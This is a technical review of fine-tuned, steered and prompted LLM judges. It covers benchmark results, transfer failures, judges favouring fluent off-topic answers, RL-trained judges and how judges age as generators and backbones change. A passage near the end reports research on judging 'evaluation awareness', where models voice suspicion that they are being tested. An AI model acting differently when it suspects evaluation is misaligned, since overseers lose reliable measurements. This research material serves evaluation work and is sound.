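Some methods leave the model frozen and adjust only its input, its output or one step in between. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) compared several of these methods with LoRA on 14 benchmarks. They aimed to predict the full spread of human ratings. If three people rate a summary 2, 4 and 5, a judge that predicts a 4 with certainty is close to the average but doesn't reflect the disagreement.

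The best calibration method used a matrix to recombine the probabilities the judge assigned to each rating. On a five-point scale, this requires learning only 30 numbers.

Steering acts inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. At one layer, the method replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αVa(x).

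V contains a few learned directions, usually eight. The values a(x) determine how far to move along each direction for input x, and α sets the overall strength. The remaining layers then run as usual. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, steering trained at most 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for LoRA.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, and lower is better in every column. The distance is zero when the predicted spread of ratings matches the human one. The error columns cover seven datasets with five-point scales, and the error rises when the model places more probability far from the ratings people gave.

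| Method | Distance from human ratings | Error when trained on the same dataset | Error when trained on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.565 | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Best calibration | 0.377 | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Steering | 0.352 | 0.473 | 0.850 |
| LoRA | 0.338 | 0.450 | 0.786 |

Calibration achieved 83% of LoRA's reduction in distance. Skewed ratings made distance easier to reduce on some benchmarks. In one collection of summaries, about 85% of the ratings for consistency and fluency were 5, so a method could do well by learning that most summaries get a 5. Ranking outputs correctly is harder. The correlation with average human scores was 0.449 for the untrained judge, 0.579 with steering and 0.630 with LoRA.

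With 100 training labels, calibration, steering and LoRA had similar errors on the three datasets that Lyu and colleagues tested. With 1,000 labels on one of those datasets, LoRA had a clearly lower error (0.451) than steering (0.482) or calibration (0.491). All three methods also used the full validation set, which contained hundreds or thousands more labelled examples.

None of the methods transferred well. When trained on a different dataset, calibration kept 60% of its improvement over the untrained judge, LoRA 48% and steering 39%. Transfer worked best between closely related criteria. Steering trained on the fluency of summaries predicted their consistency almost as well as steering trained on consistency, probably because both sets of ratings were mostly 5s. Steering trained on chatbot responses made the judge worse at rating summaries on several criteria.

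Steering also saves less time than its small size suggests. On HelpSteer2, the whole process took about 189 minutes, compared with 210 to 240 for LoRA. Steering requires access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

Janusko and colleagues modified the judge's input by placing learned vectors, called soft prompts, before the text of e-commerce conversations. To check whether any extra vectors would have the same effect, they also tried random, untrained ones. These sometimes improved a judge that had been giving nearly every reply the same score, but trained vectors did better in almost every case. They trained every soft prompt on all 9,615 training examples, so it is unclear how few would be enough.

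Transfer was limited here too. The soft prompt for Llama 3.1 8B reached an alpha of about 0.75 on toxicity in shop replies but 0.41 on ToxiGen's isolated statements.

They also trained the vectors without the written rubric. Agreement fell for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly for Qwen 3.5 9B on all three qualities. Qwen's vectors had evidently learned the grading standard from the labels. This is convenient while the standard stays the same, but if it changes, editing the rubric might have little effect on the verdicts.

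### When the written policy changes

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this problem for classifiers that detect unsafe content. Such a classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a safety policy, but it is not given the policy itself, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. As an alternative, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models of different sizes that read the policy together with the text to be classified and reason about how the policy applies. Developers change the standard by editing the policy.

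OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still be more accurate, though its announcement includes no comparison figures. Reasoning also takes more time and computing power. In some of its product launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total computing to safety reasoning. To save time and computing power in areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and sends only that content to a reasoning model.

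Developers can combine training with a written policy by using gpt-oss-safeguard, which is a fine-tuned model. OpenAI trained its internal predecessor, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks, which taught it to apply whatever policy it receives. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* shows a modest benefit from such training. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, the smaller safeguard model had an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 78.7% for the general model it was built from. On ToxicChat, a set of users' messages to a chatbot, the scores were 79.9% and 75.9%. The much larger GPT-5 Thinking scored 79.8% on the moderation data and 81.0% on ToxicChat.

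The work needed to update a judge trained on labels after a policy change depends on how many labels the change affects. If the online shop extends its return window from fourteen days to thirty, only the labels on replies about returns made between day fifteen and day thirty become wrong. The shop could have people regrade those replies, then retrain the judge on the new labels and the unaffected ones. If the judge uses optimised questions instead, the developer could edit their wording but would need to refit the regression that interprets the answers. A calibration fitted under the old policy might also be wrong, because a different share of replies would now be acceptable.

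Reweighting suits a change in priorities, such as when a developer decides that brevity should count for more than warmth. The judge's attribute comparisons remain valid, and a few hundred new labels may be enough to fit the weights. If the return window changes to thirty days, however, reweighting can't supply the new rule, so the developer would have to put it in the prompt.

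## Four open judge models tested outside their training data

The 2026 comparisons mostly fitted a judge to one task at a time, so each new task needs new labels. In 2023, four research groups tried to avoid this by building open judges that could grade answers to almost any question. They wanted a cheap replacement for GPT-4 that kept data private and did not change without notice. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but tests of these judges show clearly how a tuned judge can fail on unfamiliar material.

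*PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a judge to help developers choose training settings. Five small models answered instructions from a public dataset, and GPT-3.5 picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers dropped pairs if GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which left 300,000 training examples. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used GPT-4 to score the answers in 100,000 pairs, at a cost of about $4,000.

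In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 wrote a verdict and an explanation for each pair, and they kept only the verdicts that matched the human choice. They trained their judge, Auto-J, on just 3,436 of these pairs and 960 single answers that GPT-4 had rated.

GPT-4 wrote almost all the training data for the Prometheus judge (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023). It expanded 50 handwritten rubrics to 1,000 and wrote 20,000 instructions to go with them. For each instruction, it wrote five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. Prometheus grades answers using a rubric and a reference answer.

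| Judge | Base model | Grading format | Source of training labels | Source of test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA | Pairs | GPT-3.5 | People |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | Pairs | GPT-4 | GPT-4, rechecked by the researchers |
| Auto-J | Llama 2 | Pairs and single answers | GPT-4, filtered by human choices | People |
| Prometheus | Llama 2 | Single answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

### Agreement with the model that wrote the labels

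When GPT-4 writes both the training and test labels, accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4. If a judge learns GPT-4's mistakes in training and repeats them, the test counts them as correct.

Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, and say that this surpasses the agreement between people, which was at most 82% on MT-Bench. But the two figures measure different things, because JudgeLM was trained to imitate GPT-4's judgments, while the people reached their verdicts independently. The researchers checked and corrected the test labels, but they still treat GPT-4's annotations as the ground truth in their results.

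The largest JudgeLM matched 75.2% of PandaLM's human labels. That test is probably easier than ordinary grading, because Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which their three annotators strongly disagreed, keeping about 1,000 of 2,500.

JudgeLM's size mattered more than the number of training examples. The version with 33 billion parameters matched 85.4% of GPT-4's labels after training on 3,500 examples, while the version with 7 billion parameters matched 83.7% after training on 100,000.

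The Prometheus labels are even less like ordinary grades, because each label is the score GPT-4 was told to aim for when it wrote the answer. For example, the researchers told GPT-4 to write an answer that deserved a 2, and 2 became the label. On a test made the same way, Prometheus-13B's scores correlated with the labels at 0.864, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4's own grades. Prometheus was therefore better than GPT-4 at recovering the intended score, but that does not make it a better judge of quality.

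Kim and colleagues also compared Prometheus with GPT-4's ordinary grades on three outside sets of questions. The correlation was about 0.47 on each, while repeated runs of the same GPT-4 version correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.95. Kim and colleagues suggest that the outside questions were shorter and less detailed than those in the training data.

Correlation with human scores looked much better, at 0.897 for Prometheus and 0.882 for GPT-4, but the comparison covered only 45 answers and left out code and mathematics. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-13B agreed with the human votes 57.7% of the time and GPT-4 63.9%.

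### Each judge on the others' tests

Huang and colleagues ran the four judges on one another's test sets, changing the prompts only as much as each format required. The first three columns of results give the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels, and the last gives the correlation with the labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
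| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, comparing two answers | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus was not trained to compare answers, and it scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test, which is worse than guessing at random among win, loss and tie. Its score rose to 54.2% when the researchers had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, so the unfamiliar format caused much of the failure. Whole-number grades from 1 to 5 also produce many ties, which probably explains part of the remaining gap.

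The judges performed better on new material when the format was familiar. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM. Auto-J transferred best overall and was the only one of the four trained on both formats. Its base model was also larger than those of the two 7B judges, so the training format may not fully explain its advantage.

All four judges had trained on single questions and answers, so conversations with several turns were also an unfamiliar format. On MT-Bench they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. Answers from today's models can be a further source of error, but none of these tests included them.

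### Polished answers to the wrong question

Suppose the online shop's chatbot gives two replies to the question about opened headphones. One says, "No, the limit is fourteen days." The other is a friendly, well-organised guide to packing a parcel. The guide reads better but does not answer the question.

LLMBar, a test set from 2023, contains pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other only looks better. Huang and colleagues found that all four judges usually chose the wrong answer. On the Neighbor set, they were right 16.5% to 23.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% for GPT-4. On three similar sets, the judges scored 17.4% to 46.8% and GPT-4 about 76%.

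These judges scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because they were responding to fluency or length, which favored the wrong answer. Even on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the wrong answer has no such advantage, they scored only 53% to 70%, while GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

The results suggest that the judges succeeded on their own tests partly by favoring surface quality. In training pairs written by small models, the more fluent answer was probably often the better one too, so a judge could do well without checking whether an answer followed the instruction. The results do not show how often a judge would be misled in everyday use, because the misleading pairs are unusual by design.

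Huang and colleagues suggest another cause. Language models learn to write fluent, detailed text, so they may prefer it when they grade. In support, they trained a judge from DeBERTa, an encoder that does not generate text, and it did better than the four judges on all the misleading sets. But it scored only 26.9% on Neighbor and below 50% on two of the other three sets, so learning to generate text cannot be the only cause.

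### A classifier for one task

To test their claim that fine-tuning had turned the judges into single-task classifiers, Huang and colleagues trained three new judges on each of the four training sets. The first was a Vicuna model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a small layer that produced only a class or score. The third was DeBERTa-v3-large, which is about 20 times smaller.

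| Trained and tested on | Vicuna, writing text | Vicuna, classifier | DeBERTa, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM data (% correct) | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| PandaLM data (% correct) | 72.4 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Auto-J data (% correct) | 47.6 | 46.8 | 31.7 |
| Prometheus data (correlation) | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa, a small encoder, nearly matched the language models on three of the four datasets. The researchers attribute its failure on the fourth, Auto-J's, to long examples, since DeBERTa could process only 512 tokens. It also had a lower F1 score than the generative Vicuna model on PandaLM's test (51.8% against 60.8%), which suggests that it handled the rarer verdicts less well.

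The three judges also made similar mistakes. On the Prometheus test, their scores correlated more strongly with one another (0.95 to 0.98) than with the labels. They would have agreed less if their errors had been independent. Apparently, all three had learned the same patterns from the same data, and the larger model's ability to write and reason had added little.

The evidence on instructions is more mixed. Asking Auto-J specifically about factuality made little difference, but instructing it to compare safety raised its accuracy on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had kept some ability to use instructions.

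Auto-J's training may explain why it often ignored instructions. GPT-4 was given detailed grading criteria when it wrote the training judgments, but Li and colleagues left these criteria out of Auto-J's input because, in early experiments that included them, the model often just paraphrased them. The training therefore did little to teach Auto-J that different instructions call for different verdicts.

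Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so worked examples can hurt untuned judges too. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict provides better support for the diagnosis. This raised GPT-3.5's score from 64.4% to 70.0%, but JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format and wrote no reasoning first.

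More varied training can reduce this rigidity. Zhu and colleagues found that when a judge was trained without reference answers, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 73.1% if the prompt included one, although a reference should make grading easier. A judge trained on a mix of examples with and without references scored 76.9% without a reference and 80.4% with one.

### Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4

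A developer can use a narrow judge for familiar cases and a stronger model for the rest. Huang and colleagues tested this by measuring a tuned judge's confidence in each output and sending the half with the lowest confidence to GPT-4.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The researchers measured how spread out these probabilities were:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v).

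Here T is the number of tokens in the output, and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t. A higher H means less certainty. If a judge gives one verdict a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, H for that step is 0.33, and at 0.5 each it is 0.69. The researchers also tried subtracting the base model's H for the same output, to isolate the certainty that came from fine-tuning, but on average this made little difference.

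The measure did separate easier cases from harder ones. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM's accuracy was 79.8% on the half of cases where it was most certain, which implies about 57% on the other half.

Over four test sets, referring half the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5% and Auto-J's from 69.1% to 77.2%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 scored alone. Referring a random half would have given about 74%, so roughly three points of the improvement came from choosing which cases to refer, and the rest came from using GPT-4 at all.

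Referring uncertain cases works only if the judge is uncertain when it is wrong. The four test sets did not include the misleading LLMBar pairs, where a judge that prefers polished answers might be confidently wrong. A developer could check for confident errors by also having people grade a random sample of the confident cases.

In the version published in *Findings of the ACL* in 2025, Huang and colleagues removed the mention of referral from the abstract but kept the conclusion that a fine-tuned judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4.

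### Training judges to reason first

In 2025, several groups trained judges with reinforcement learning instead of having them imitate existing judgments. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict several times for the same pair of answers. Training rewards the attempts that reach the correct verdict, which makes similar outputs more likely. This method should help if tuned judges fail because they learn to classify without reasoning.

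*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest comparison with the older judges because it uses JudgeLM's training data and PandaLM's human-labelled test. The table gives the percentage of verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that matched the labels.

| Training | JudgeLM test, GPT-4 labels | PandaLM test, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| Copying GPT-4's judgments | 82.0 | 73.6 |
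| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 78.3 |

Reinforcement learning beat copying by 4.7 points on the test from outside the training data, but by only 1.7 on JudgeLM's own test. Writing the explanation first is probably not enough to produce this gain, because JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4 stayed about the same when Zhu and colleagues trained it to explain its verdict before scoring.

PandaLM's test is still close to the training data, since both contain short answers from small models of the same period. Learning to reason from one dataset did not make JudgeLRM a general judge, and it did badly on more distant material. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy at 75.2% on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and 53.1% on another test, RMB. GPT-4o scored 86.7% and 73.8%.

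RM-R1 trained its judges on more varied data and in two stages. They first learned to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then went through reinforcement learning. The paper argues that imitation alone often makes a model overfit to patterns in the training data, much as Huang and colleagues had found. An RM-R1 judge first classifies the question. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself before reading the answers. For ordinary conversation, it writes a rubric and weights each criterion.

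The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% across RewardBench, RMB and RM-Bench, compared with 77.7% for GPT-4o. It outscored GPT-4o on RewardBench and RM-Bench but not on RMB.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on 22,000 pairs of answers without human labels. For general questions, they had a model alter the question and answer the altered version, which gave a plausible answer to the wrong question, much like the misleading answers in LLMBar. For mathematics, they used answers with the wrong final result. The judge earned the full reward only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders.

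Training raised the 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy on pairs with a checkable answer from 65.7% to 72.9%. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The small gain is consistent with the tests on creative writing, where reasoning did not reliably help judges predict what readers preferred. It may also reflect J1's training pairs, which included errors and irrelevant answers but no examples of human taste.

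Rewarding only the verdict can also teach a judge to reach it for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that judges improved further when researchers also supervised the judges' reasoning.

### Tuned and general judges on public benchmarks

On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, J1's training raised its score from 48.6% to 60.0%. A pair counted only if the judge was right with the two responses shown in either order. General reasoning models from the same period did better without any training as judges, with o1-mini scoring 64.2% and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scoring 68.9%.

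Later scores are higher, but they are hard to compare with J1's because the scoring differs. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* lists 78.8% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 88.3% for a reasoning judge built to train another model. When the developers limited its output to 4,096 tokens, the score fell to 83.7% because some responses ended before the verdict. They needed the judge for Indian languages but had not checked it against human preferences in those languages.

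General models have also improved. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% on JudgeBench without being tuned as a judge. A strong general model may now need no further training to decide which answer is correct.

The original RewardBench is less useful for comparing current judges. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that top scores are close to the maximum and that the test favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. This bias is a milder form of the circularity in JudgeLM's test. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, mostly from questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier tests had not used. In most of its parts, the judge must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

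| Judge | Type | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned, no written reasoning | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

A small tuned judge had the highest average, even though it gives a score without writing any reasoning. Gemini led it by 12 points in mathematics, where working out the answer helps most. The prompted models date from 2025, and there appear to be no published scores for the frontier models of late 2026. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers leave out part of the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, omits questions that have several correct answers.

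Malik and colleagues followed LLMBar's method for the on-topic test, using slightly altered questions to produce answers that miss the point. Skywork chose correctly 98.4% of the time, well ahead of both prompted models. The pairs may be easier than LLMBar's, but the result shows that a tuned judge can avoid the 2023 judges' mistake of choosing a fluent answer to the wrong question.

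## How tuned judges age as the models they grade improve

A benchmark score describes how well a judge grades answers from the models available at the time. Developers often keep using a tuned judge after better generators have replaced the ones whose answers it learned from. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues measured how this affects the judge's grading. This ageing is more gradual than the loss of the TruthfulQA judge when OpenAI withdrew its base model, and it can affect a judge even when the grading format is familiar.

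### Separating questions from responses

A judge's input can change in two ways. Customers of the online shop might start asking about a new product line, which changes the questions. Or the shop might move its chatbot to a newer model, which changes the style of the replies and the mistakes in them. Singh and colleagues write the inputs of a pairwise judge as

X = Q × R × R,

where Q is the distribution of questions and R the distribution of responses. They then changed one while holding the other fixed.

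The researchers used two collections of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, business and psychology. Each generator answered every question 20 times. The researchers then paired two responses from the same generator, one that reached the correct final answer and one that did not.

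The answer key determines which response is better, so the label does not depend on anyone's opinion. Both responses come from the same generator, so the judge cannot succeed by recognising the better model's style. However, a question yields a pair only if the generator sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. The data from weak generators therefore lacks the hardest questions, and the data from strong generators lacks the easiest. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers used only questions that appeared in both the weak and the strong data.

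The weak generators solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems on a single try. They were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, all released between June and October 2024. The strong generators, which included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50% and came out between September 2024 and March 2025. Most were also larger than the weak ones, so the comparison mixes age with size.

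### Training and scoring the judges

The researchers built judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, and never trained a judge on its own base model's responses. For DeepScaleR, they trained each judge on 70,000 response pairs, either all weak or all strong. GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each pair, with reasoning, and the researchers used the answer key to identify which judgments had the right verdict.

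Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the correct judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the other. The third recipe combines the two losses.

The study reports consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders:

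consistent accuracy = pairs judged correctly in both orders / all pairs.

A judge that always picks the first response has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of zero. A judge that flips a coin each time has a consistent accuracy of 25%. Consistent accuracies therefore look low beside ordinary ones.

### Old judges on new responses

Here are the scores for Mistral Small 24B with the combined recipe, on DeepScaleR questions that were not in the training data.

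| Judge | Weak responses (%) | Strong responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Trained on weak responses | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Trained on strong responses | 68.5 | 71.1 |

The paper's measures are differences between cells of such a table. Below, Acc is consistent accuracy, its subscript identifies the test responses, and J's subscript identifies the responses the judge J was trained on.

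- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2. The old judge is less accurate on new responses than on old ones.
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) = 71.1 − 65.2 = 5.9. Training on new responses recovers most of the loss.
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9. The new judge is slightly worse than the old one on old responses.
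- CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) = 68.5 − 71.1 = −2.6. The new judge is less accurate on old responses than on new ones.

The next table gives the first three measures for all nine DeepScaleR judges, in percentage points.

| Base model | Recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
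| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every old judge did worse on strong responses, and retraining helped every time. With 2,500 test pairs, chance could shift a difference by two or three points, so the smallest differences mean little individually. The paper suggests that larger judges gain more from retraining, and its text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral Small. But the raw scores show that gain for Ministral 8B and no clear effect of size.

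The FutureProof figures overstate the harm done by old training data, because the untrained models also did worse on strong responses. They lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, or about 3.5 on average, compared with an average of 3.6 for the tuned judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 untuned models check one another's solutions and found that errors were harder to detect when they came from strong generators than from weak ones.

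RefreshAdvantage, which averaged 4.1 points, is a better measure of staleness because it compares both judges on the same test. Most of the gain seems to come from matching the training responses to the ones being graded, since the retrained judges lost an average of 1.1 points on weak responses. They should have improved there too if strong responses were simply better training material.

Retraining may matter less in other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, where the researchers trained only the two Mistral models, the old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong responses and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. The retrained judges also graded weak responses about as well as the old judges did, or slightly better.

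### Updating an old judge

A developer could also continue training the old judge on new responses instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this by training each old DeepScaleR judge with DPO for one pass through the strong training data. The table shows consistent accuracy on strong responses.

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge, updated | New judge, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
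| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The paper concludes that the benefit of retraining from scratch largely disappears after such an update. However, the figure it cites shows the updated judge's gain over the old one, which was near zero for two of the three models. The judges retrained from scratch were still about four points ahead of the updated ones.

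The updated judges' accuracy was more even across old and new responses, which the paper presents as an advantage. But for two of the models, this was mainly because accuracy on old responses fell by one or two points.

The new judges had the advantage of three passes through the strong data, so a longer update might have closed the gap. The result also depended on a DPO setting that controls how close the judge stays to its starting point. With a looser setting, two of the updated judges did worse on strong responses than before the update. The study did not test mixing old and new responses in one training set.

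### New questions

To test the effect of new questions, the researchers compared two sets of fresh responses from the same generators. One set answered questions from the judge's training data, and the other answered questions that were not in that data.

The tuned judges did worse on unseen questions in 17 of 18 DeepScaleR comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. Mistral Small with the combined recipe dropped the most, from 81.3% to 71.1%. On MMLU-Pro, the drops ranged from 1.2 to 4.5 points.

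This drop comes from training, unlike the drop on strong responses. Each untrained model's scores on the two sets of DeepScaleR questions differed by at most 1.7 points. A tuned judge has probably memorised something about its training questions, such as their correct answers, which helps it grade new responses to them.

This can be useful for a fixed benchmark such as TruthfulQA, but a shop's customers keep asking new things, so the shop should test its judge on conversations about unfamiliar problems. Reusing questions from the training data could inflate the measured accuracy by as much as the change of generator lowers it.

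### How far the results reach

The study covers only questions with a correct answer. Stronger generators make subtler mistakes in mathematics. In customer service or fiction, the main change might instead be in tone, length or structure, so a judge's accuracy could fall more or less than it did in the study. Results differed considerably even between the two subjects tested.

The judges were also small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and learned by imitating or comparing GPT-4o's judgments. The study did not include judges trained with reinforcement learning, such as J1 and RM-R1, which may age differently.

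The strong generators are now old, and they failed at least half of the DeepScaleR problems. The method becomes harder to use as models improve, because a generator that is nearly always right produces few pairs of right and wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B already produced such pairs for only 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Getting pairs from today's models would require harder problems, and their remaining mistakes may be of a different kind.

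The only prompted judges in the comparison were the untrained base models. Old tuned judges beat them by 6 to 28 points on strong DeepScaleR responses, so ageing removed only part of the benefit of tuning. But the paper gives no scores for GPT-4o or any other leading model as a judge, which a developer would need to choose between retraining and prompting.

### Prompted judges change too

A prompted judge can also lose accuracy when its inputs change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift, and notes that it can happen even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Moving the prompt to a newer model may help, but it can also change the grading standard.

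In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same two prompts with successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. Newer versions did not consistently agree better with people. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the other.

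In the first case, the correlation with human grades fell only from 0.609 to 0.557, so much of the lost agreement may reflect a different use of the scale, which recalibration could partly correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a similar problem that Sunkavalli found in essay grading. Each of five version changes made the grading harsher or more lenient. One would have lowered a school's average by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, although its pupils' writing was the same. Calibration against human-graded essays removed the false decline.

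Other changes are harder to repair. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had judges score machine learning research proposals. After an update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of its selections for the top 30% changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not notice the problem. Updates to Qwen and Gemma made those judges better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

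Small upgrades may also make no measurable difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined six upgrades, each to the next larger Qwen3 model or the next MiniMax release. Only two of the 18 tests showed a statistically significant gain, both for the move from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter one.

### Larger gains over several generations

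Some tasks show much larger improvements. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, needed a judge of evaluation awareness, meaning how clearly a model says that it suspects a test. An auditor model put other models through simulated scenarios, and one of the researchers rated 65 of the transcripts from 1 to 10. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the judges' scores. Some judges scored only evaluation awareness, while others scored about forty qualities in a single call.

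| Judge | Scoring one quality | Scoring all qualities together |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.815 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.701 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.490 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.247 | 0.162 |

With the same one-quality prompt, the correlation rose from 0.247 for GPT-5.4 to 0.701 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was higher still for Opus 5. The researchers considered the two older GPT models unusable for this measure. Changing the model raised the correlation far more than simplifying the task, which added 0.05 for Opus 5 and 0.09 for GPT-5.4.

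The exact figures are uncertain. The only human rater could see the judges' scores and explanations, though not which model had written them, and this may have biased the ratings towards the judges with the most persuasive explanations. Every transcript in the sample had also been flagged by at least one judge, so the test could not reveal cases that all the judges missed. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-5.4 and the newer models.

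### Tuning against a moving baseline

Someone who tunes a judge is competing with future prompted models as well as current ones. Suppose a tuned judge agrees with people on 80% of replies and the best prompted judge on 72%. A year later, the team adopts a new chatbot, and the tuned judge agrees with people on 76% of the new replies. A newly released model, using the old prompt, agrees on 77%. The tuned judge has lost only four points, but it now trails by one because the best prompted judge has gained five.

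Retraining might restore the tuned judge to 80%, but the shop would have to pay people to grade the new replies. Singh and colleagues got their new labels almost for free from an answer key. Most human standards have no such key, so a developer should budget for new labels each time the generator changes enough to need retraining.

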